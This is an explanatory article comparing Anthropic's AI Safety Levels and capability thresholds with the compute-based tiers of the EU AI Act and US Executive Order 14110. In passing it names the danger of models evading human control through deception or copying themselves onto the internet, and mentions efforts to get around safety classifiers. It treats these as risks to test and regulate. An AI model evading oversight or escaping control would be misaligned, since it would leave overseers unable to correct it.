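# How AI Developers' Safety Levels Shaped the Tiers in AI Legislation

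## What developer safety levels are and what laws measure instead

A safety-level scheme is a policy in which an AI developer ranks its models by the dangerous things they can do and commits to stronger safeguards at each higher rank. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, calling the policy its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and the ranks AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Other developers followed with their own schemes. From 2024, legislators in the European Union, and then in US states, passed laws about the same models and many of the same dangers.

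These laws also have tiers, and developers in higher tiers have more obligations. But legislators mostly defined the tiers by numbers that a company can take from its own records, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, the cost of that training, or the company's annual revenue. Whether a law applies seldom depends on a model's abilities, which decide most things in a developer's own scheme.

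### Levels, thresholds and a promise

Anthropic (2023) modelled its levels loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for laboratories that handle dangerous biological material. ASL-1 was for models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about biological weapons that is too unreliable to be useful. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level and thought its competitors' best models belonged there too. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a much higher threshold than US legislators later chose.

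Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 and above. It promised to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model, and conceded that the biosafety analogy fails at these levels because they cover AI systems that nobody has built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist.

Anthropic reorganised its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in October 2024 with version 2.0 of its policy. Before then, "ASL-3" meant both a kind of model and a set of safeguards. After that, it meant only the safeguards, and a separate list of capability thresholds determined when Anthropic had to apply them. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has four such thresholds.

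| Capability threshold | What a model at the threshold can do | What Anthropic then required of itself |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security safeguards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 safeguards of both kinds, which Anthropic had not yet written |
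| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security safeguards, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up progress in AI itself | At least ASL-4 security safeguards, and probably a similar written case |

This list has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic committed only to keep assessing that ability, because it could not yet say what level of ability would require what safeguards. The company had also become less sure that dangerous abilities fall into levels. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define each level before reaching the one below, giving as a reason that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is awkward for anyone who wants to write tiers into a statute, because Anthropic is the company that made tiers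 popular.

The safeguards are of two kinds. Deployment safeguards govern use, and at ASL-3 they must withstand persistent attempts to get dangerous help from the model. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. At ASL-2 they are meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3 they are meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and less targeted state hacking, and Anthropic expected this to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its staff. A threshold does not always require both kinds, as the AI R&D-4 row shows.

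The levels had force because Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause training or delay a release whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to put the matching safeguards in place. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. By version 2.2 of the policy, the commitment had more steps. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could use quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If that was not possible, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would not train any model of equal or greater capability until the ASL-3 security safeguards were ready.

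Anthropic also gave itself more room to relax its promise. In 2023 it said that other companies' dangerous models did not excuse its own, and that it could imagine loosening the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being close to causing a global catastrophe. Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its extra contribution to the danger would be small. It would then openly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The board of directors could amend the whole policy, and in February 2026 the company replaced it with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

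### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Only one set of higher safeguards, ASL-3, came into use under the 2023–2025 design. Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3 in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had stayed at ASL-2 but had improved on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. The company therefore decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model and to use them even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

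Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical document released with the model, reports the test results. An internal team examined many snapshots of the model taken during training, including some not trained to refuse harmful requests, and compiled the scores that any snapshot achieved. Another internal team criticised its report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then made the decision.

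The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, an improvement ("uplift") of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times was acceptable and that 5 times or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 limit, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3.

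That caution looks reasonable because the measurement is rough. The internet group's average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. The same Opus 4 score would give an uplift of more than 5 times if that average were 12%, the bottom of the margin, and about 1.7 times if it were 38%, the top. A trial of this size cannot show whether the uplift is in the safe zone or the dangerous one.

Other tests were also inconclusive. Anthropic gave Opus 4 two long virology tasks, treating a score below 50% as reassuring and one above 80% as a sign that the threshold had been reached. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as the danger level and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. A further test, on virology questions with images, was no longer informative because even Sonnet 3.7 scored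 above the human experts.

Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was safely below the CBRN-3 threshold, so its policy required it to treat the model as though it had passed the threshold. The company never found that Opus 4 had actually passed it, and it ruled out any need for ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, had an uplift of 1.70 times and stayed at ASL-2.

In practice, ASL-3 meant adding AI models called classifiers, which read users' messages and Opus 4's answers and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic also added rewards for outsiders who reported ways around the classifiers, exemptions for vetted organisations with a legitimate need, limits on how fast data could leave its systems, and a rule that certain actions need authorisation from two people. It described all this as provisional and reserved the right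 to return to ASL-2 if further tests cleared the model. Anthropic later concluded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the standard had proved feasible. However, Anthropic had set the standard it had to meet, and had adjusted it in the month of the release. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, and its only change was that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand attacks by employees with standing access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic argued that theft by such insiders added little to the risks in question.

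### When to test

Testing on this scale is slow and expensive, and no developer repeats it for every small update. Anthropic needed a faster, cheaper way to decide when a full assessment was due, so it used something close to an input proxy, which is a quantity that goes into making a model and is used to estimate what the model can do.

Version 2.2 required a full assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. This meant either a rise of 4 times or more in "effective compute" or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer chose to order an assessment.

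Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. Effective compute adjusts that count for better methods. If a new technique lets a developer get from a given number of operations what used to take twice as many, effective compute doubles while the count stays the same. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the gain in performance on relevant tasks that would come from multiplying the original model's training compute by K. Effective compute is therefore expressed as an amount of input but measured through performance, for example on coding and science problems. Anthropic called this measurement an open research question. Its six-month rule used calendar time as a simpler proxy because the company had no better way to measure the improvements made over time.

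The 2023 version explains the figure of 4. Anthropic meant its tests to go off while a model would still need about 6 times more effective compute to become truly dangerous. Even if a model barely passed as safe, its effective compute would have grown only 4 times by the next test, leaving room to stop before it used up the sixfold margin. In 2024 the company dropped that margin because it no longer believed the science of testing could support so precise a number, but it kept the fourfold interval. It also lengthened the accompanying time interval from three months to six, having found that the three-month cycle made its teams test often rather than well.

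A footnote in version 2.2 shows how much effective compute differs from a raw count of operations. Anthropic estimated that the computation used for the leading models grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year from 2018 to 2024. More efficient algorithms added a further factor of 2.8 a year, and improvements made after the main training run added another factor of 3, on an informal guess. Together these give growth of roughly 35 times a year, but a raw count includes only the factor of 4.2. Without the last factor, which Anthropic tracked by elapsed time, effective compute grows just under 12 times a year and rises fourfold in a little less than seven months. The two conditions for a new assessment would therefore be met at about the same time, at least by a developer that kept to the trend.

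Under Anthropic's policy, effective compute determined whether a model needed a new assessment, while evidence about its capabilities determined which safeguards it needed. Claude Opus 4.1, a modest update released in August 2025, met neither condition for a new assessment relative to Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025). Anthropic ran some automated tests voluntarily and kept the model under ASL-3 because the doubt about Opus 4's capabilities also applied to it.

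The division had exceptions. For the pause described above, Anthropic defined a model of "comparable or greater" capability as one with at least the same effective compute. AI R&D-5 in the table is also defined in terms of effective compute, as a rise of about 1,000 times within one year.

### Whom a law covers, and when it asks for more

A statute needs both a coverage test, which determines which models or developers the law applies to, and an escalation trigger, which determines when a model or developer already covered has to do more. People discussing "thresholds" often confuse the two.

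Anthropic had little need for a coverage test because it was writing rules for itself, and they applied to every Claude model, with ASL-2 as the floor. Legislators write for companies they may never have heard of, most of which build nothing dangerous and would like to confirm that they are exempt without hiring a laboratory to test their models. A capability threshold is poorly suited to deciding who is covered, since a company can learn whether its model has crossed one only by running the tests that the law is supposed to require. Training compute and revenue are known before any testing, however well or poorly they measure danger.

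A law that uses a compute threshold to decide which models it covers can still follow the developers' approach. The RSP also used a quantity akin to compute to single out models that deserved a closer look. Legislators could use compute to set coverage and capability to determine what the law then requires, either by naming dangerous abilities in the statute or by requiring each developer to name them in its own safety framework (the document in which it explains how it assesses and limits severe risks). They could also use size for both purposes, so that a company with more revenue has more duties whatever its models can do. Both laws would contain a compute threshold, but only the first would keep the central idea of a safety-level scheme.

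Developers' and legislators' measures differ even where they play the same role. Anthropic compared each model with its own previous one, so the threshold rose as its models advanced. Legislators generally set a fixed number of computing operations, and they count the operations actually performed, without adjusting for better methods.

### Counting the operations

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer. For most large language models a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

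training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the weights mentioned above) and D is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, and if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N should include only those.

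Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta disclosed both its parameter count (405 billion) and its number of training tokens (about 15.6 trillion).

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that place it in the strictest tier once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that much. American texts, starting with the presidential executive order of October 2023, have repeatedly used a threshold of 10^26, and Llama reaches only 38% of it. Meta would have had to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed it. The same model, with the same abilities, is therefore above one threshold and below the other. Neither threshold measures whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, which Anthropic tried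 to find out in its two-day trials.

### How to tell borrowing from resemblance

Developers and legislators were thinking about the same problem in the same years, so their texts may share ideas even where neither influenced the other. It helps to grade the evidence of influence by its strength.

The best evidence of borrowing is a drafter's own statement of where an idea came from. In the clearest early example, a company borrowed from governments. In 2023 Anthropic credited its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to a framework being developed by ARC Evals, a non-profit later renamed METR, and to "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States. A 2024 bill that resembles the RSP may therefore owe some of that resemblance to a shared source.

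Matching wording is weaker evidence. When a later text repeats distinctive terms or an unusual structure, its drafter has probably read the earlier one, though both texts may have drawn on a third. In October 2023, a month after the RSP appeared, the British government issued guidance on what it called "responsible capability scaling". *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, compared the guidance with the RSP and described the general idea as a series of rising risk levels, roughly tied to a model's size or capabilities, with stricter measures at each. The name and structure are both close to Anthropic's, but Anthropic had just named British proposals among its own sources, so the resemblance alone does not show who followed whom.

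The weakest grade is parallel invention, where two texts share an idea and nothing else connects them. Stricter rules for more dangerous things are an old idea, as the biosafety levels show, and a legislator can arrive at tiers without having read a developer's policy. Similarly, by 2020 researchers had published evidence that the performance of language models improves predictably as training compute grows, and anyone at a company or in a ministry who knew that work could have thought of using compute to monitor performance. A compute threshold in a statute is therefore poor evidence of borrowing from the RSP unless a drafter acknowledges the borrowing or the wording shows it.

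## 2023: the first safety levels and the first compute lines

Before Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, American policymakers had already heard suggestions that they choose which AI models to regulate based on what a model can do or how much computation was used to train it. By the end of October, President Biden had put a compute threshold into an executive order, and the British government had recommended something like Anthropic's levels to leading developers. EU negotiators were still bargaining over the AI Act.

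### Sam Altman at the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing for models "above a threshold of capabilities". When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would issue licences and could revoke them. Models would have to pass set tests before release, including, for example, one for whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet. Independent auditors would check that the models met the standards.

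Senator Jon Ossoff said any such law would need a section defining what it covered, and asked Altman to try drafting one. Altman replied that a compute threshold would be easiest, though he was not sure it would be best. He said the threshold would have to change over time, falling as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to list the abilities that would bring a model under licensing, which he thought would be harder but more accurate. Either way, he wanted lighter rules for start-ups, individual researchers and the open-source community.

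Ossoff then asked which abilities Altman had in mind. Altman gave two impromptu examples: persuading or manipulating people, and helping to create new biological agents. The second is close to the thresholds that developers later adopted. The first would be hard to write into law, since any competent chatbot can change somebody's mind about something. A statute would have to define how much influence counts and how to measure it. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not want licensing for the capabilities of existing models. He therefore needed a threshold that GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model, did not cross but some successor would, and he could not point to a test that would locate that threshold.

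Altman was proposing capability as a coverage test, which Anthropic's policy never needed.

Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted legislators to regulate uses of AI rather than models, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She saw the same approach in the EU's draft AI Act. Under such a law, a model's training compute and general ability would have little effect on which rules applied. Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator could not easily sort models by use.

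### An example of 10^26

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) took up the problem that Ossoff had raised. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted to regulate "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Their examples were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control.

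The definition includes the word "could" because many of the duties the paper proposed would begin before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. But a regulator would then have to estimate how likely a model was to have dangerous abilities before deciding whether the law applied. Some of the paper's authors disliked this and preferred to cover any attempt to advance general capabilities, for example by including models trained with more compute than any system already in use.

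An appendix adds the stricter requirement that a company should know whether the law covers a planned model before training it. Tests of a finished model cannot meet this requirement, and the authors knew of no rigorous way to predict dangerous abilities in advance. The appendix sets out several options without choosing one.

The simplest was a compute threshold, and they gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. Models trained with more compute tend to have broader and deeper abilities, so they are probably more likely to have dangerous ones. A compute threshold is objective, and developers can apply it in advance because they plan the compute for a training run carefully. It also tends to cover companies that can afford to comply. The authors estimated that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone.

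The link between compute and danger is weaker than the link between compute and general performance. As Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge, researchers can predict from compute how well a model will do at its training task, such as guessing the next word of a text, but this is an unreliable guide to how well it will do at any particular job. Some abilities may also appear unexpectedly. Regulators can therefore use a compute threshold to identify models worth testing, but not to determine which are dangerous.

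The paper identified two further problems with the threshold. First, algorithms improve, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable, and more likely to be dangerous, every year. The paper suggested a formula that would lower the threshold as models scored better on standard tests, much as US law adjusts sums of money for inflation. Second, a developer could publish a model that falls below the threshold, and someone else could train it further until it exceeded the threshold. The paper suggested minimal rules on the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount of compute.

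Another option, which followed capability more closely, was to exempt any model that regulators expected to perform worse than one already shown to be safe. The exemption would widen as regulators learned more, but they would have to predict whether a new model would outperform an old one. A model trained with less compute might still do better because of a new algorithm or better data, and the information needed to judge this might be confidential and hard to interpret.

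Whatever the definition, the authors wanted a clear exemption for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, and suggested that it might cover everything below 10^26 FLOP. An exemption is more modest than a danger threshold, because it treats models below the number as safe enough to leave alone without implying anything about those above it.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted risk assessments to determine the safeguards for models the law covered, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted release to no release at all. So by July 2023, a published proposal already allowed for compute to determine which models the law covered and capability to determine how it treated them. The proposal could not have drawn on the published RSP, which came out two months later, but the two may well have shared sources, since Anderljung and colleagues thanked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for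 his input.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives the models that most concerned the government a name of their own, "dual-use foundation model". Such a model

- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns without human labels);
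- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- is useful in a wide range of contexts; and
- performs at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or "could be easily modified" to do so.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. A model can meet the definition even if it has safeguards, because the definition covers what the model could do without them.

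This is a capability threshold, and its wording is close to that of *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper describes models evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order has "through means of deception or obfuscation". The order also uses the paper's example of 10^26. These two matches are good evidence that the drafters had read the July paper, or that both texts drew on an earlier one. The evidence that they borrowed from the RSP is much weaker. They had six weeks to read it, but the order has no levels, no safeguards attached to levels and no commitment to pause. The order also mentions models that can replicate themselves, which concerned Anthropic too, but Altman had already raised that with the Senate in May.

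A company could not tell from the definition alone whether it had to report anything. The definition included no test or passing score, and the order did not make anyone responsible for deciding doubtful cases. The timetable made this worse because the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from developers, while the government's guidelines for testing models were not due for 270 days. Companies would have had to classify their models about six months before receiving the guidelines.

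The White House therefore told the department to write "technical conditions" for the reporting duty, and supplied numbers to use in the meantime. Developers had to report on

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations; and
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, with more than 10^23 operations.

In practice, these numbers determined which models were covered, and they could leave out models that fitted the description. For example, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens (the amount Meta later used for Llama 3.1 405B) takes about 2.8 × 10^24 operations by the formula given earlier, roughly a thirty-sixth of the general threshold. If that model could help a novice make a chemical weapon, it would meet the capability part of the definition, but its developer would not have to report it under the interim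 numbers.

The biological threshold could err in the other direction, by covering models outside the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences may fall outside that definition because it has far fewer than tens of billions of parameters and is useless outside biology. Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow models out of their proposal and thought more targeted rules might suit such models better. The drafters allowed somewhat for small specialised models that could be dangerous by setting the biological threshold a thousand times lower than the general one. They did not explain in the order how they chose either number.

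A separate provision of the order used compute as a direct substitute for capability. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with "potential capabilities" for malicious cyber activity. The department was to determine which models had such capabilities and, until then, to treat a model as having them if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general model threshold in under 12 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

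Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of their safety tests. No test result triggered stricter requirements under these reporting provisions. A developer whose model did alarmingly well on a weapons test had to report the result to the government, along with any safety measures it had taken, but the provisions did not require it to add safeguards or delay release.

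President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack. The order had lasted less than 15 months, but state legislators had already begun using the 10^26 threshold in their own bills.

### Responsible capability scaling in Britain

Three days before Biden signed his order, and shortly before an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published guidance that took nearly the opposite approach, because it was voluntary and put capability first. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* offers the few organisations at the cutting edge of AI "a potential menu" of practices in nine parts. The first part, "responsible capability scaling", is a way for companies to manage risk as their models become more capable and to prepare for more dangerous ones. The government developed this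 part specifically for frontier systems, not less capable ones. Because the guidance imposed no legal duties, it did not need a precise test of which companies it covered.

This guidance is the most likely of the year's proposals and government texts described here to have drawn on the RSP. In September the technology secretary had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces answers that the company sent in a letter of 5 October, beginning with responsible capability scaling. British officials therefore had Anthropic's account three weeks before they published the guidance. They also said that they had worked with companies, academics and civil society throughout the time they were developing it. The UK Government's announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*,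 called responsible capability scaling a new framework that several companies were "already putting into action".

That comes close to crediting industry, but it does not show that the idea came from Anthropic. Anthropic had credited ARC Evals with the framework behind the RSP, and its letter used headings the government had supplied. Officials were also hearing from other companies and from researchers, so the RSP is probably one of several sources for the guidance.

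The guidance was more detailed than Anthropic's RSP on some points, and Anderson-Samways and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used it to assess the RSP. They started from the 27 practices that the government listed under responsible capability scaling. Four researchers each independently chose six that seemed essential to reducing catastrophic risk. They kept the practices that at least two of them had chosen, merged two that overlapped, and compared the RSP with the resulting seven. They relied on their judgement for the comparison and gave no scores.

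They thought Anthropic did well on several practices, especially its commitment to pause development when safeguards were not ready, which they wanted other companies to copy. Their main criticism was that its risk thresholds were too high and too vague. Anthropic had tentatively suggested that a model might reach ASL-4 when the risk from AI misuse in a field such as biological weapons equalled the risk that existed without AI. The researchers cited an estimate that the existing risk of a biological catastrophe is about 1 in 100 a year. In other industries, the highest risk regulators tolerate of an accident killing 1,000 or more people is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion a year. On these figures, Anthropic's threshold was at least 100 times too high.

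Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively proposed placing ASL-4 within that range and ASL-3 a hundred times lower. Outsiders could then compare the levels with other industries, but nobody could measure a model against them directly. To turn a result like the one from Anthropic's later trial with Claude Opus 4 into a yearly probability of catastrophe, a company would have to estimate how many people would try to make a weapon and how often they would succeed. The researchers thought a government or industry body should eventually standardise the thresholds.

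The researchers' other criticisms were easier to act on. The 2023 policy mentioned contacting governments only in an extreme emergency when Anthropic might suspend its own restrictions, while the British guidance recommended telling the authorities whenever a model crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic had also delayed outside verification until ASL-4, but the researchers wanted independent experts to check its test results starting at ASL-3.

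## The EU AI Act, 2023–2024: a capability standard with a compute presumption

The EU's AI Act began as a law about uses of AI. In 2021 the European Commission proposed banning a few uses, setting strict rules for those it considered high-risk and requiring transparency for some others. Under that proposal, companies that built models for others to use had few duties beyond cooperating with those users. The political agreement of 8 December 2023 added rules for the models themselves. It divided general-purpose models into two classes and placed heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

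Like the White House in October 2023, the negotiators combined a compute threshold with a description of what models can do. The description is the Act's legal standard, and a model above the threshold is only presumed to meet it. A company may try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission may also decide that a model below the threshold meets the standard.

### From three tiers to two

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, started with very different positions. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It wanted duties only for general-purpose systems that might serve a high-risk use, and developers could avoid those duties by ruling out such uses in their terms (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). In June 2023, Parliament voted for duties on every foundation model, then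 the usual term for a large general-purpose model. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts.

Tiers were a way to combine these positions. According to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), the Commission orally suggested two tiers at a negotiating session on 2 and 3 October. All foundation models would follow basic practices such as documentation and testing, and some would also face duties such as outside audits. Two weeks later, the Spanish government, then chairing the Council, circulated a three-tier plan. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI* (2023), a joint statement with several European AI companies, describes two of those tiers as transparency rules for all foundation models and additional requirements for "very capable" ones.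 The remaining tier covered general-purpose systems "at scale", meaning those with very many users.

Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, found that by 1 December France, Germany and Italy were calling for "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements, while Parliament insisted on binding ones. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, warned that failure to agree in December could delay the law considerably or even prevent its adoption, because voters would elect a new Parliament the following summer.

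The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a leaked draft of 6 December, has two classes of model and the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It drops the tier for widely used systems, but the Commission could still move a model into the stricter class on grounds that include its number of users. It keeps self-regulation in a weaker form, as codes of practice that companies could follow to show that they met binding duties.

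### Why 10^25

According to Kutterer, the negotiators took up compute thresholds late and considered values from 10^21 to 10^26 floating-point operations. A threshold of 10^21 for the strict class would have made the division into classes pointless, since training even a small language model with a billion parameters now typically takes about a hundred times that much compute.

The Commission has explained the purpose of the 10^25 threshold better than the calculation behind it. Its question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), says the aim was to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing. TechCrunch reported that, at a press briefing after the deal, the Commission called the number an initial threshold meant for the current generation of frontier models, but claimed that legislators had not considered whether it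 would cover GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. That seems unlikely, since both models belonged to the generation the threshold was meant for.

The threshold of 10^25 fits the stated purpose. The day after the agreement, Hacker (2023), a law professor, knew of very few models above it: GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two others. He thought the threshold was too high for that reason. The American threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered none of them. A much lower threshold would have reached smaller companies at a time when Mistral, a French developer, was complaining loudly about the burden of the Act. The Commission's explanations don't show whether this affected the choice.

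In an October 2023 lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google had urged the negotiators not to count compute at all. It argued that compute predicts ability only while a model's design, training method and data stay the same, and developers keep changing all of them. A small model trained to imitate a large one, for example, may perform far better than its compute suggests. Google also pointed out that two models trained with equal compute would not be equally safe if only one had been carefully tested. It preferred testing what models can do, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

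The argument about imitation is serious, and the Commission's later rules on counting compute do not fully answer it. The comparison of the two models is weaker, because a threshold that decides who has to test cannot depend on whether a company has already tested. Google also conceded that the tests it wanted were not yet established, and proposed that experts develop them later in codes of practice. This left the negotiators without a capability test to write into the law that December. They expressed a similar worry in Recital 111 of the Act's preamble, which says that people may understand a model's full abilities better only after it is on the market and describes training compute as one of the "relevant approximations" of capability.

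### How a model enters the strict class

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

This standard ranks a model against other models and does not refer to any dangerous ability. Under Article 51, a model can stop counting as having high-impact capabilities because others have overtaken it, whereas a model that could significantly help a novice obtain a biological weapon would remain above the CBRN-3 threshold in Anthropic's policy however good its competitors became. In its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission confirmed that it does not regard the standard as a fixed level.

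The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. This threshold is fixed, but the capability standard rises as the leading models improve. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading models grew about 4.2 times a year from 2018 to 2024, a figure Anthropic's policy also used. At that pace, a leading model in December 2026 would use more than 70 times as much compute as one in December 2023, and the presumption would cover many models well behind the best.

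Under Article 52, a provider (the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name) must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week period starts then. If it is below, they must keep monitoring the total for the rest of the model's life.

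Under Article 52, a provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. The most natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. For example, a company whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations might submit benchmark scores far below those of the leading models. The Commission would consider those scores together with how far the model exceeded the threshold. The provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

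A provider cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its model's safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce, so safeguards help a provider meet its duties but do not remove those duties. Google had wanted the opposite in 2023, when it recommended benchmarks partly because they would take account of safety measures.

A model trained with less than 10^25 operations can still have high-impact capabilities, and if it does, its provider owes the heavier duties immediately. But according to the European Commission, a provider has to notify only when a model crosses that compute threshold or results from a large modification of a model already in the class. The law can therefore cover an unusually efficient model because of its capabilities without requiring its provider to notify.

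**Designation (Article 51 and Annex XIII).** The Commission can place such a model in the class if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include the model's parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, measured capabilities, market reach and number of registered users. Kutterer notes that a model counts as having a large market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

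The criteria make designation much broader than the presumption. A model of moderate ability might qualify because many businesses depend on it, whereas none of the developers' safety-level schemes described so far ranks models by how widely they are used. A provider that disagrees with a designation may request a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

Under Article 51, the Commission can amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It does this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act. It could raise the threshold as training compute grows, or lower it as small models become more capable.

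### What the class adds

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of many open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but lose the exemption if the model is in the systemic-risk class. Under Article 55, providers in that class must also

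- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay; and
- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

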